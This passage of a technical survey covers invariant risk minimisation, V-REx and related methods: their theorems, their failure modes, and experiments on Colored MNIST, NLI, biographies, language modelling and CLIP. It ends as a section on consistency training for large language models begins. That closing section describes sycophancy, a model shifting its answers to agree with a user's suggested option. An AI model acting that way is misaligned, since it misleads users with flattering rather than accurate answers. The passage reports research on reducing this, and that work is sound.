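2(0.64 × 3 − 0.8 × 2) = 0.64 when s = 1

2(0.64 × 9 − 0.8 × 8) = −1.28 when s = 4

The signs differ because 0.8 is too large for the first environment and too small for the second. The penalty is the sum of the squares, about 2.05. The table compares several predictors.

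| Predictor | Risk, s = 1 | Risk, s = 4 | Gradient, s = 1 | Gradient, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8X₂ | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.64 | −1.28 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (2/7)X₁ + (5/7)X₂ | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

ERM chooses the fourth predictor if both environments supply equal amounts of data. This predictor relies mostly on the shortcut and has a much lower risk than X₁ in both environments. But if the variance of the noise in X₂ rises to 100 while s is 1, this predictor's risk rises to about 51, whereas the risk of X₁ stays at 1. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, points out more generally that a system that models the true process can have a higher training error than one that models spurious correlations.

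A small λ is not enough to change the choice. IRMv1 prefers X₁ to 0.8X₂ only when λ is above about 1.6, and prefers it to the ERM solution only when λ is above about 4.8. To see what happens as λ grows without limit, write a general linear predictor as aX₁ + bX₂. Its gradient is

2{s[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b²}

This is zero at two different values of s only if the square bracket and b² are both zero. So b = 0, and a is either 0 or 1. The only predictors without a penalty are X₁ and the constant zero, and X₁ has the lower risk. Two environments are therefore enough to find the cause in this example.

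Other methods fail in this example. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the risk in the worst environment amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments, so it also relies on X₂. The test by Peters and colleagues rejects X₁, because the noise around it has a different variance in each environment.

### Comparing the risks directly

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a simpler penalty called V-REx. It minimises

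β Var(R¹, …, R^m) + Σ_e R^e

where m is the number of environments and β sets the weight of the penalty. If a model depends on a shortcut that is stronger in some environments than in others, its risk should vary between them. Equalising the risks can mean making the model worse in the environment where it does best.

V-REx fails on the linear example. The correct predictor, X₁, has risks of 1 and 4, so the penalty counts against it. The only linear predictor with equal risks is X₂ with a coefficient of 1, so a very large β makes the model rely entirely on the shortcut. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx performs poorly when the noise in Y differs between environments, because it cannot distinguish a hard environment from one that the model has learned badly.

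V-REx has an advantage over IRM when the distribution of inputs differs between environments, for example if one environment contains far more of some digits than another. In experiments on images of digits with such differences, V-REx did better than IRM.

### Colored MNIST

Those images come from Colored MNIST, the standard demonstration of IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 another, then reversed the label of a random 25% of the images. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. A model that classifies images perfectly by digit matches the label 75% of the time in all three environments.

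| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

V-REx succeeds here because the digit predicts the label equally well in every environment, so a model that uses only the digit has the same risk in each.

These results overstate what either method can do without data from the test environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose λ and other settings partly by looking at test-environment accuracy, and that nobody knows a principled way to choose λ without doing so. Krueger and colleagues reused these settings. They also tested V-REx in DomainBed, a benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that lets researchers choose settings using only held-out data from the training environments.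 On its version of Colored MNIST, ERM scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%. The penalties can remove the shortcut, but researchers may not be able to tell from the training data which setting achieves this.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* covers linear models. It assumes that

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε

where Z₁ is a set of hidden features, γ is the same in every environment, and the noise ε has an average of zero and is independent of Z₁. Other hidden features, Z₂, may be correlated with Z₁ and with the noise in any way. The model sees only X, a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂ from which it is possible to recover Z₁.

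Let d be the number of dimensions of X, and r the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent directions that it keeps. If there are more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and they differ enough from one another, then any linear representation of rank r that satisfies the constraint in training also satisfies it in every other environment of this kind. With ten dimensions and a rank of five, this means at least eight environments. The theorem also asks for more than it needs in some cases. In the linear example above, the representation that keeps only X₁ has a rank of one, so the theorem requires at least four environments, although two are enough.

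Kamath and colleagues prove that far fewer environments can suffice if the inputs and labels take finitely many values and every probability is an analytic function of some parameter, which roughly means that its behaviour over a small range determines its behaviour everywhere. Under these conditions, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the family's invariances. This result applies to the original two-level problem, but for the linear version behind IRMv1, their proof needs infinitely many training environments. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many may not be enough, because the probabilities can behave differently outside the range covered in training.

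V-REx has its own guarantee for linear systems. If the environments include three different interventions on each input variable, a model with the same risk in every environment must use the true causal coefficients. This assumes that the data include all the causes of Y, and that the environments don't change how those causes produce Y or the amount of noise in Y.

The theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues covers only linear models, so it does not guarantee that IRM works with a neural network. They tried to extend it to non-linear models but could not find a suitable condition on the environments.

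### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how many environments IRM requires in a simple model of classification. The label is +1 or −1. Given the label, the invariant features follow a normal distribution that is the same in every environment, and the shortcuts follow a normal distribution that depends on the environment. Let E be the number of environments and d_e the number of dimensions in which the shortcuts vary. If the input is a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when E is greater than d_e. Otherwise, some predictor that uses the shortcuts satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

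IRM can fail because several unstable shortcuts can add up to a stable one. Take two shortcuts, each with noise of variance 1. When the label is +1, their averages are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. When the label is −1, the signs reverse. Each shortcut predicts the label better in one environment than in the other, but their sum averages 3 or −3 in both. The best weight on the sum is the same in both environments, so the sum meets IRM's test for invariance. In a new environment where both averages change sign, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of 2 and 2 would have revealed the problem, because their sum would average 4 instead of 3 for the label +1.

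Neither more data from the same two environments nor better optimisation would help. The result already assumes unlimited data, and the shortcut predictor is the true minimum of the IRM objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor that uses only shortcuts can satisfy the constraint and beat the best invariant predictor in every training environment where the shortcuts are strong enough.

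This is a serious problem for language because the data for training a judge might come from only three or four sources, while the possible shortcuts include position, length, format and tone, among others.

### Non-linear models

With non-linear models, having enough training environments no longer guarantees that IRM will ignore the shortcuts. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features in a region around the training environments but, like ERM, also uses the shortcuts everywhere else. Almost all the training data lie in that region, so the IRM penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of shortcut dimensions grows. If a test environment is far enough from all the training environments, nearly all its data lie outside the region, where the predictor gives the same answers as ERM. If the shortcuts' correlation with the label also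 reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of the test examples.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. A neural network might settle on a simpler rule that treats all inputs alike, but the objective does little to favour that rule. In high dimensions, telling the two apart would take exponentially many examples, and the bad predictor has a lower risk on the few training points that fall in the second region. The argument also applies to V-REx and similar penalties.

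Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM has no fundamental advantage over ERM in this setting. If the training environments cover the range of possible test environments, ERM should also do well. If they do not, the invariance seen in training may not hold in the test environments.

### When IRMv1 accepts a shortcut

Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem in the step from IRM to IRMv1. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, X₁ for the digit and X₂ for the colour. Each bit equals the label, +1 or −1, unless a random error reverses it. With the error rates of the original task, IRM and the linear version behind IRMv1 both learn to use only the digit. They give different results when X₁ is reversed in 10% of cases and X₂ is reversed in 20% of cases in one environment and 25% in the other.

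The table shows the average label value in these environments, counted as positive when the label matches the digit, and the linear version's prediction.

| | Average, colour wrong 20% | Average, colour wrong 25% | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour agree | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.956 |
| Digit and colour disagree | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.294 |

The averages differ between environments, so this predictor is not invariant. IRMv1 accepts it anyway because the gradient only shows whether scaling all the predictions by the same factor would lower the risk. The predictor is slightly too confident when the bits agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling the predictions down would lower the risk in the first case and raise it in the second. These effects cancel in both environments, so the gradient is zero.

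In a test environment where the colour is wrong 90% of the time, this predictor has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor. The approximate penalty is therefore worse than no penalty here. All three predictors follow the digit when choosing a label, so they have the same accuracy and their losses differ only because their confidence differs.

Adding environments does not necessarily help. The linear version chooses the same predictor however many are added, if the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these error rates, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, although it had done better than ERM on the original task. It did worse than ERM when the network processed shape and colour separately.

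Limited data are also a problem, because random variation makes even a true invariance look slightly imperfect. In one example with three environments, changing the error rates by half a percentage point or less left the constant zero as the only predictor that the linear version accepts. A moderate λ allows for such small differences, but also allows some use of the shortcut.

Even under the exact form of IRM, an invariant predictor can have a risk that varies between environments. Kamath and colleagues give a case with two invariant predictors. One has a risk of 0.47 in every environment, but IRM picks the other, which has a lower risk in every training environment and a higher risk elsewhere.

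### Models that fit the training data exactly

A large network can often fit every training example. Its risk is then close to zero in every environment, and so are the gradients that IRMv1 penalises and the variance that V-REx penalises. The penalties therefore have almost no effect, whether the model recognised the relevant features or memorised the exceptions to a shortcut. Lopez-Paz suggests that networks commonly memorise, quickly learning a simple pattern that covers most of the examples and then memorising the rest.

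Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that the problem is not limited to particular penalties. They study linear classifiers in two environments that differ only in how strongly a shortcut predicts the label. In some settings with many more dimensions than examples, some method can find a nearly invariant classifier. Yet any method that fits all the training data, with even a small margin, almost certainly produces a classifier that is wrong at least half the time in some environment. Classifiers that are invariant and also fit the training data do exist in these settings, but no method can reliably find them from that data.

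Suppose the shortcut is present in the first environment and absent from the second. A linear classifier learned from data is essentially a weighted sum of the training examples. To keep the shortcut out of that sum, the weights on the first environment's examples must add up to about zero. But when the data has many dimensions, each example consists mostly of its own random noise, so the classifier can fit an example only by giving it some positive weight. It therefore cannot fit every example in the first environment and also keep their total weight near zero.

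Wald and colleagues ran a simulation with 800 examples from the first environment and 100 from the second. With few dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx and three similar methods were clearly more robust than ERM. As the number of dimensions grew, all five began to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM.

Their remedy has two stages. They first train a separate classifier on part of the data from each environment, allowing it to fit that data exactly. They then use the remaining data to learn how to combine the two classifiers, and apply the invariance constraint only at this stage. The combination has two weights, so it cannot memorise the data. In the simulation, this method stayed robust as the dimensions increased. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, they used a fairness penalty to make the rate of missed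 waterbirds similar on land and water backgrounds. The penalty stopped working in ordinary training once the model could fit all the data, but in a version of the two-stage method it reduced the gap between the two rates by about 20% at every model size.

The proof covers only linear classifiers, and a non-linear model might behave differently. It is still a reason for caution when fine-tuning a large language model with an invariance penalty on a few thousand examples, because such a model can usually fit them all.

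### Games and information bottlenecks

Several later methods try to fix problems with IRM. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) replaces the two-level problem with a game. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model's prediction is the average of the classifiers' outputs. Training updates the classifiers in turn, changing each one to lower the risk of the average in its own environment. It stops at an equilibrium, where changing any one classifier alone cannot lower the risk in its environment. Under fairly general conditions, the predictors at equilibrium are exactly those that satisfy IRM's constraint.

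The game needs no gradient penalty and allows non-linear classifiers, so it avoids the approximation that Kamath and colleagues criticise. It does not help when there are too few environments, because a sum of shortcuts that satisfies IRM's constraint is also an equilibrium of the game.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) deals with tasks in which the invariant features fully determine the label. Suppose X₁ is always 1 or −1 and the label is its sign, while X₂ is a shortcut that is also 1 or −1 in training. A classifier that uses the sign of X₁ + 0.1X₂ makes no errors in any training environment, so the constraint does not reject it. If X₂ is −100 in a new environment, the classifier is wrong whenever X₁ is 1.

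An information bottleneck addresses this by favouring the representation that carries the least information among those that satisfy the constraint. X₁ takes two values and X₁ + 0.1X₂ takes four, so the bottleneck removes the shortcut. The proof covers linear classification and still assumes a limit on how far new environments differ from the training data. The bottleneck could also discard a useful feature if the bottleneck term is weighted too heavily.

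For non-linear models, *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) obtains a guarantee by assuming that, given the label and the environment, the hidden features follow a distribution from a particular family. This assumption avoids the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but it is hard to check for text.

### Identifying causes from three environments

A recent theorem seems to contradict the finding that IRM needs many environments. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that one base environment and two auxiliary ones can be enough to work out which variables cause which, for any number of variables and even if the relations are non-linear. An earlier paper by Montagna, *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025), had shown this only for normally distributed noise.

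The proof assumes that each variable is a fixed function of its causes and its own noise term, and that only the distributions of the noise terms change between environments. It starts from the gradient of the log-probability of the data. Subtracting the gradient in an auxiliary environment from the gradient in the base environment cancels a term that depends only on the fixed functions.

For a variable that causes nothing else, the remaining quantity is the product of a factor that depends on the fixed functions, which is the same for both auxiliary environments, and a factor that depends only on the variable's own noise. Dividing the quantity for one auxiliary environment by that for the other cancels the shared factor, so the ratio depends only on that noise and is independent of all the other variables. For a variable with effects, the ratio generally depends on the noise in those effects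 too. One can therefore find a variable with no effects, remove it, and repeat until all the variables are in causal order.

Montagna and Locatello tested an algorithm based on this idea on simulated data, with 3,000 observations from each of three environments. The estimated order ruled out about 10% of the true causal links in systems of three variables and about 30% in systems of 20. Four established methods did no better than guessing, but they were designed for data from a single environment, and the researchers had chosen systems whose causal order cannot be inferred from such data. They describe the algorithm mainly as a check on the theory.

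Montagna and Locatello start with a table of measured variables that includes every common cause, and try to find the causal links between them. IRM instead starts with an input such as an image or a text, in which the relevant variables are hidden, and has to construct features that predict one target. Montagna and Locatello note that when the hidden variables can be mixed arbitrarily, known results require the number of environments to grow with the number of variables. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern for IRM.

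The new theorem and IRM also make different assumptions about how environments differ. The theorem requires every noise term to change and every mechanism to stay fixed, including the one that produces the shortcut. IRM requires only the relation between the target and its causes to stay fixed. The linear example violates the theorem's conditions because the noise in X₂ has a variance of 1 in both environments, although IRM solves it. If the better answer tends to come first in one dataset and second in another, the mechanism that links quality to position has changed, which IRM allows but the theorem does not.

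## What IRM has achieved on text

IRM needs training data from environments that differ in how a shortcut relates to the answer. For images of digits, researchers can create such environments by colouring the digits. For text, they can use existing sources, such as different reviewers, or build environments around a shortcut they already know about. IRM has done much better with built environments than with existing ones.

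### Environments that come with the data

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested IRM and several other methods on *WILDS*, a benchmark whose environments arise naturally. IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) summarises two of the benchmark's text tasks. In one, a model predicts star ratings from Amazon reviews, and the environments are 7,676 individual reviewers. In the other, it detects toxic comments, and the environments are eight demographic groups.

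The result may be explained by natural environments differing in many ways at once. A lenient reviewer might give five stars for praise that earns four from a stricter one. The relation between text and rating then varies between reviewers, as any shortcut does, which violates IRM's main assumption. The Amazon training data also contain only about 200 reviews per reviewer, and Kamath and colleagues showed that limited data can make even a true invariance look imperfect.

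### Environments built around a known bias

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) built their own environments in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, which moves from an artificial task to a realistic one. These environments all differ in the strength of a known bias, although Grunenwald and colleagues describe the study as using MNLI's genres as environments.

In the artificial task, the premise and the hypothesis were single letters, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if they matched. An extra letter agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. When the test completely reversed this relation, ordinary training scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

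The second task used SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind as MNLI. Dranker and colleagues put a special token in front of each hypothesis and fine-tuned BERT. The token matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other. On test data where the token never matched the label, ordinary training scored 79.2% and IRM scored 83.5%. A model trained without the tokens scored 88.9%. In the training data, the sentences give the right answer about 90% of the time and the token only 80%, so the token was less useful to ordinary training.

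For the realistic task, they first trained a model on only the shortcut, for instance a BERT given the hypothesis without the premise. They used its confident predictions to separate examples where the shortcut worked (the model was right) from those where it misled (the model was wrong). They mixed the two kinds of example in a ratio of 70 to 30 in one environment and 90 to 10 in the other, and added examples on which the shortcut gave little information. The table shows accuracy for SNLI, where the shortcut was the hypothesis alone, and an F1 score that gives both labels equal weight for MNLI, where the shortcut was word overlap.

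| Test examples | SNLI, ERM | SNLI, IRM | MNLI, ERM | MNLI, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut works | 97.4 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Shortcut says little | 84.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| Shortcut misleads | 62.6 | 65.1 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

IRM gained 2.5 points on the misleading SNLI examples and lost 6 points on those where the shortcut worked. The MNLI gain was smaller than the variation between training runs, and it came entirely from entailed pairs with little word overlap. On non-entailed pairs with high overlap, the kind that exposes the shortcut in HANS, IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training. It did no better on HANS, where both models correctly classified fewer than 1% of the non-entailed examples of simple word overlap.

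Dranker and colleagues found that IRM did best when the bias was strong and common and the dataset was large. With less data, some runs gave nearly the same prediction for every input, and their accuracy was close to chance. For the word-overlap bias, IRM beat ordinary training only at the largest dataset size they tried.

### Language modelling across environments

Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, applied the game version of IRM to filling in missing words. Their model has a separate output layer for each environment. Training takes the environments in turn, and each step updates the current environment's output layer and the shared body of the model.

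In one experiment, Peyrard and colleagues used two training environments, one with clean Wikipedia articles and the other with the same kind of article as raw web pages, full of formatting code. They measured perplexity on clean text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model's prediction is spread across. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, perplexity was 4.71 after ordinary training and 4.43 after invariant training.

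Another experiment dealt with gender. The first environment was ordinary text, and the second was text in which a program had swapped every gendered word for its counterpart. Peyrard and colleagues then hid a gendered word in a test sentence and compared the scores s_f and s_m that the model gave to the female and male options. Their measure of bias is

1 − H(s_f/(s_f + s_m))

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice in bits. If the model gives "he" four times the score of "she", the bias is 0.28, and if it gives them equal scores, the bias is zero.

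With equal amounts of original and swapped text, ordinary training reduced the bias about as much as invariant training did. But invariant training matched that result with a tenth as much swapped text as original text. This is a practical advantage, although someone still has to name the bias and write the list of words to swap.

The benefit was smaller when the environments were existing sources. Peyrard and colleagues trained on 11 of the collections in the Pile, a large and varied set of texts, and tested on nine others. DistilBERT's perplexity on the new collections fell from 31.5 to 30.3, and its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 72.1 to 72.5. Perplexity on the familiar collections fell much more, from 26.0 to 20.3. Giving up unstable shortcuts should normally make a model worse on familiar data, so much of this improvement probably has another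 cause. Averaging several output layers without the turn-taking lowered perplexity on the familiar collections to 22.3.

Peyrard and colleagues say that the choice of environments defines which correlations count as spurious, and that we should not expect an arbitrary split to help. They leave open how to choose a good split.

### Stereotypes that return during fine-tuning

Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023) address a different problem in *Causal-Debias*: fine-tuning can restore a stereotype that an earlier step removed. They measured stereotypes with SEAT, a set of tests of how strongly a model's representations link, for example, gendered words with careers or family. A score of zero means no link. An earlier method, Auto-Debias, had reduced BERT's average score from 0.35 to 0.14, but fine-tuning on a sentiment task raised it to 0.38.

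Zhou and colleagues therefore remove the stereotypes during fine-tuning. They copy sentences that contain gendered words or words such as "nurse" and "engineer", and swap the gendered words in each copy. They add similar sentences from other collections, so that the groups appear in more varied contexts. The demographic groups serve as environments. The training loss includes the average of the groups' risks plus the variance of those risks, so it resembles V-REx more than IRMv1.

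After fine-tuning on sentiment, BERT's SEAT score was 0.11 with this method and 0.29 with ordinary training, with accuracies of 92.9% and 92.7% respectively. The method also gave lower SEAT scores on a grammar task (0.11 against 0.18) and a question-answering task (0.15 against 0.37). It sometimes reduced task performance more; for example, RoBERTa's score on the grammar task fell from 57.6 to 54.1.

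These results show little about what the invariance penalty does alone. Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, and stereotypes increased most when they removed the sentences from other collections. The penalty mainly helped the model keep its accuracy. The results are also limited because SEAT measures associations in the representations, and a model with a low score can still treat men and women differently in its decisions. Zhou and colleagues warn that such tests can detect a bias but cannot show that there is none.

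### Three ways a shortcut can arise

Grunenwald and colleagues asked whether IRM's success on text depends on how the shortcut came to be correlated with the label. They compared three ways this correlation can arise, which correspond to the causal structures that Veitch and colleagues distinguished.

In the first, the label produces the shortcut. The researchers inserted a word before every common function word, such as "the" or "of", and made the inserted word depend on the label. For example, "moon" might go with unhelpful reviews and "sun" with helpful ones. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

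In the second, a hidden variable affected both the label and the inserted word. The word matched the hidden variable 99% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while the hidden variable's effect on the label stayed the same.

The third origin is selection, which requires no inserted words. The researchers chose examples so that an existing feature matched the label in 70% of the examples in one environment and 90% in the other. For book reviews, the feature was the star rating, so most of the helpful reviews were favourable. For film descriptions, it was length, so most romances had long descriptions and most thrillers had short ones.

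The experiments combined each origin with three tasks: predicting whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling romances from thrillers by their descriptions. In the test data, the shortcut always indicated the wrong label.

A frozen DistilBERT turned each text into 768 numbers, the average of its final hidden states. Only a linear classifier on top of these numbers was trained. Ordinary training and IRM used the same features and the same number of weights, so any difference between them came from the training objective.

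### Results when the shortcut reverses

IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations. Each cell gives the accuracy on the reversed data, first for ordinary training and then for IRM.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces it | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
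| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

The gains range from 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points, because it discarded a feature that was still useful there.

Grunenwald and colleagues then varied the gap between the two environments. With no gap, IRM had no difference to detect. A small gap was often enough for it to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. They also flipped some of the training labels at random, which makes the text less predictive of the label. On book reviews with the label-produced shortcut, accuracy under ordinary training fell from 41.2% to 6.1% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 25%, while accuracy under IRM stayed at about 67%.

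The results for a hidden common cause are less certain than they appear in the table. In a preliminary search for a good penalty weight, λ, ordinary training beat every version of IRM on this kind of shortcut, for all three tasks and at all four levels of label noise. On news topics with 20% noise, ordinary training scored 81.4% in the search but 24.4% in the main experiment. The search averaged over different shortcut strengths, but Grunenwald and colleagues do not explain such a large gap, and they describe IRM as consistently better in both.

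They also chose λ by accuracy on reversed data, as Arjovsky and colleagues had partly done with Colored MNIST. Someone with a real dataset would not normally have such data. Dranker and colleagues chose their settings without it, so their small gains are a more realistic guide to what a user could expect.

### Biographies and actors' names

Two further experiments used shortcuts closer to those in real text. The first used Bias in Bios, the collection of biographies labelled by occupation and gender. Each classifier had to tell a mostly male occupation from a mostly female one. The person's gender matched the occupation's majority gender in 99% of the biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test data.

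Across ten pairs of occupations, IRM raised mean test accuracy to 78.78%, from 43.35% with ordinary training. The gain was larger for similar occupations (28.3% to 72.3%) than for very different ones (58.4% to 85.3%), because a rapper is easier than a paralegal to tell apart from a nurse by the text. For attorneys and paralegals, however, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing.

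The association between gender and occupation exists in the original data, but the researchers set its strength in each environment by resampling. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because the text otherwise distinguished the occupations so clearly that gender hardly affected the predictions. In a separate test with six occupations, a model trained the ordinary way scored 70.6% even when the association was reversed, so relying on gender may hurt performance less when the task offers more distinct choices.

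The second experiment put actors' names into 5% of a set of film reviews. In one environment, Morgan Freeman's name always went with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. In the other, this pairing held 85% of the time. A model may already associate these names with particular kinds of film, so they are not neutral tokens.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested each review in its original form, with the name that fitted its sentiment, and with the name that did not. The table shows overall accuracy, then by how many percentage points the misleading name lowered accuracy on negative and positive reviews. A negative number means that the misleading name raised accuracy.

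| Training | Overall accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

A weak penalty reduced the model's reliance on the names a little and slightly improved its accuracy. The strongest penalty gave the lowest average loss but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. That average is low partly because a loss on negative reviews and a gain on positive ones cancel. If we ignore the signs, the average effect of a misleading name is 6.2 points at λ = 75 and 10.0 at λ = 100, so the stronger penalty made the model more sensitive to the names. Signed averages have the same weakness in tests for bias, and Grunenwald and colleagues recommend reporting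 the two classes separately.

### How far the results carry over

The largest of these gains, 38 to 58 points, came with inserted words when the label produced the shortcut. In the most similar experiment by Dranker and colleagues, IRM added about four points. Grunenwald and colleagues made models more likely to rely on the shortcut by repeating the word throughout the text and flipping 20% of the training labels. They also froze the encoder, while Dranker and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences on IRM's gains.

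The frozen encoder avoids the problem that Wald and colleagues found with models that fit their training data exactly. A classifier with 768 weights cannot memorise 80,000 book reviews, so the IRM penalty keeps its effect throughout training. The results apply most directly to simple classifiers trained on fixed representations, which is a common way to use a language model and takes little compute. They don't show that IRM would work when the whole model is trainable.

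The environments also suit IRM's theory unusually well. Each experiment has one designed shortcut and two environments, which is enough in the setting Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed. Real text has many shortcuts, and two sources might differ in only a few of them.

The researchers had to know the shortcut before they could build the environments. Someone with that knowledge could often use a simpler remedy, such as choosing biographies so that each occupation has equal numbers of men and women. Grunenwald and colleagues did not compare IRM with such remedies. IRM would be most valuable where two sources differ in a shortcut that nobody has identified, but experiments on text have not yet convincingly tested it in that situation.

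Another difficulty is that natural sources often contain different proportions of each label. Suppose that "dull" appears in 60% of negative reviews and 20% of positive ones on every website. If half of a site's reviews are negative, a review containing "dull" is negative 75% of the time. If only 20% are negative, the figure falls to 43%. The word therefore fails IRM's test for invariance, even though its relation to sentiment has not changed. Grunenwald and colleagues discuss this problem and avoid it by balancing the labels in every environment, so their success with film genres does not show that IRM can handle it.

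### Inferring environments from pooled data

Many datasets don't record where each example came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to reconstruct useful environments from the pooled data. They first train an ordinary reference model, then divide the examples into two environments so that this model violates IRM's constraint as much as possible. Finally, they train a new model on these environments with an invariance method.

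In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, for example, colour matches the label in 85% of the images and the digit matches it in 75%, so the reference model mostly learns colour. The split that most exposes this reliance on colour puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour's relationship to the label then reverses between the environments, whereas the digit matches the label about 75% of the time in both. IRM scored 68.4% on the test data with the inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones, compared with 13.8% for ordinary training.

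If the reference model had learned the digit instead, the same procedure would have separated the images by whether the digit matched the label, and IRM would have discarded the digit. Nothing in the pooled images indicates which feature is the shortcut, so Creager and colleagues must also assume that the reference model relies mainly on the shortcut.

They tested this by varying the share of randomly flipped labels. With more than 20% flipped, colour was the better predictor, and their method matched or beat IRM with the original environments. With fewer than 10% flipped, the reference model learned the digit and their method failed, although ordinary training did well. A user would have to know that ordinary training had gone wrong before trusting the inferred environments.

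*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) alternates between updating the environments and the invariant model, so that each update can build on the other. It also needs extra assumptions, namely two conditions on the environments and a causal graph that guarantees them. Creager and colleagues had earlier tried alternating updates but found no benefit.

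On the toxic-comment data from *WILDS*, Creager and colleagues raised accuracy for the demographic group with the worst results from 61.6% to 67.0%, while average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%. A model trained with the true groups reached 69.8% on the worst group. The gain is useful, but it isn't evidence for IRM, because the last step used a different method, which minimises the loss in the worst environment. The inferred environments were the comments that the reference model had classified correctly and those it had got wrong. Some of the comments it got wrong may have been mislabelled, in which case the method would give extra weight to labelling errors. The researchers also used the true groups in the validation data to choose their settings, so they still needed some group labels.

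### Models that combine images and text

Chen, Xiao and colleagues, in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning* (2026), use words to specify the environment when training CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They list words for object classes and words for environments, remove the environment words from the captions, and swap captions between images of the same class. Further training on these pairs teaches CLIP to match images by their class and not by their surroundings. They prove that an idealised form of this training objective is equivalent to IRM, given certain assumptions about how images and captions arise.

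Their larger model averaged 88.0% on five image benchmarks. They report 83.4% for the original CLIP, but its five scores average 84.4%. The smaller model averaged 83.6%, so the size of the image encoder may account for much of the improvement. In the same comparison, standard IRM averaged 71.6% and ordinary training 71.8%.

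## Invariance objectives in the training of large language models

IRM learns from differences that already exist between sources of data. A chatbot developer can instead create a difference by adding an irrelevant cue to a prompt, then train the model to respond as if the cue were absent. This approach, called consistency training, suits models that write free text because it doesn't require a fixed list of answers.

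### Training on the model's own clean answers

Much of this work targets sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer multiple-choice questions from clean prompts, with and without written reasoning. They then added a remark that the user thinks a certain option is correct, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce its clean response, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. They picked the suggested option at random, so the model should learn to ignore the remark rather than avoid the suggested option.

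The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. For "Are you sure?" and the order of responses, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model was fine-tuned on its own answers to clean prompts.

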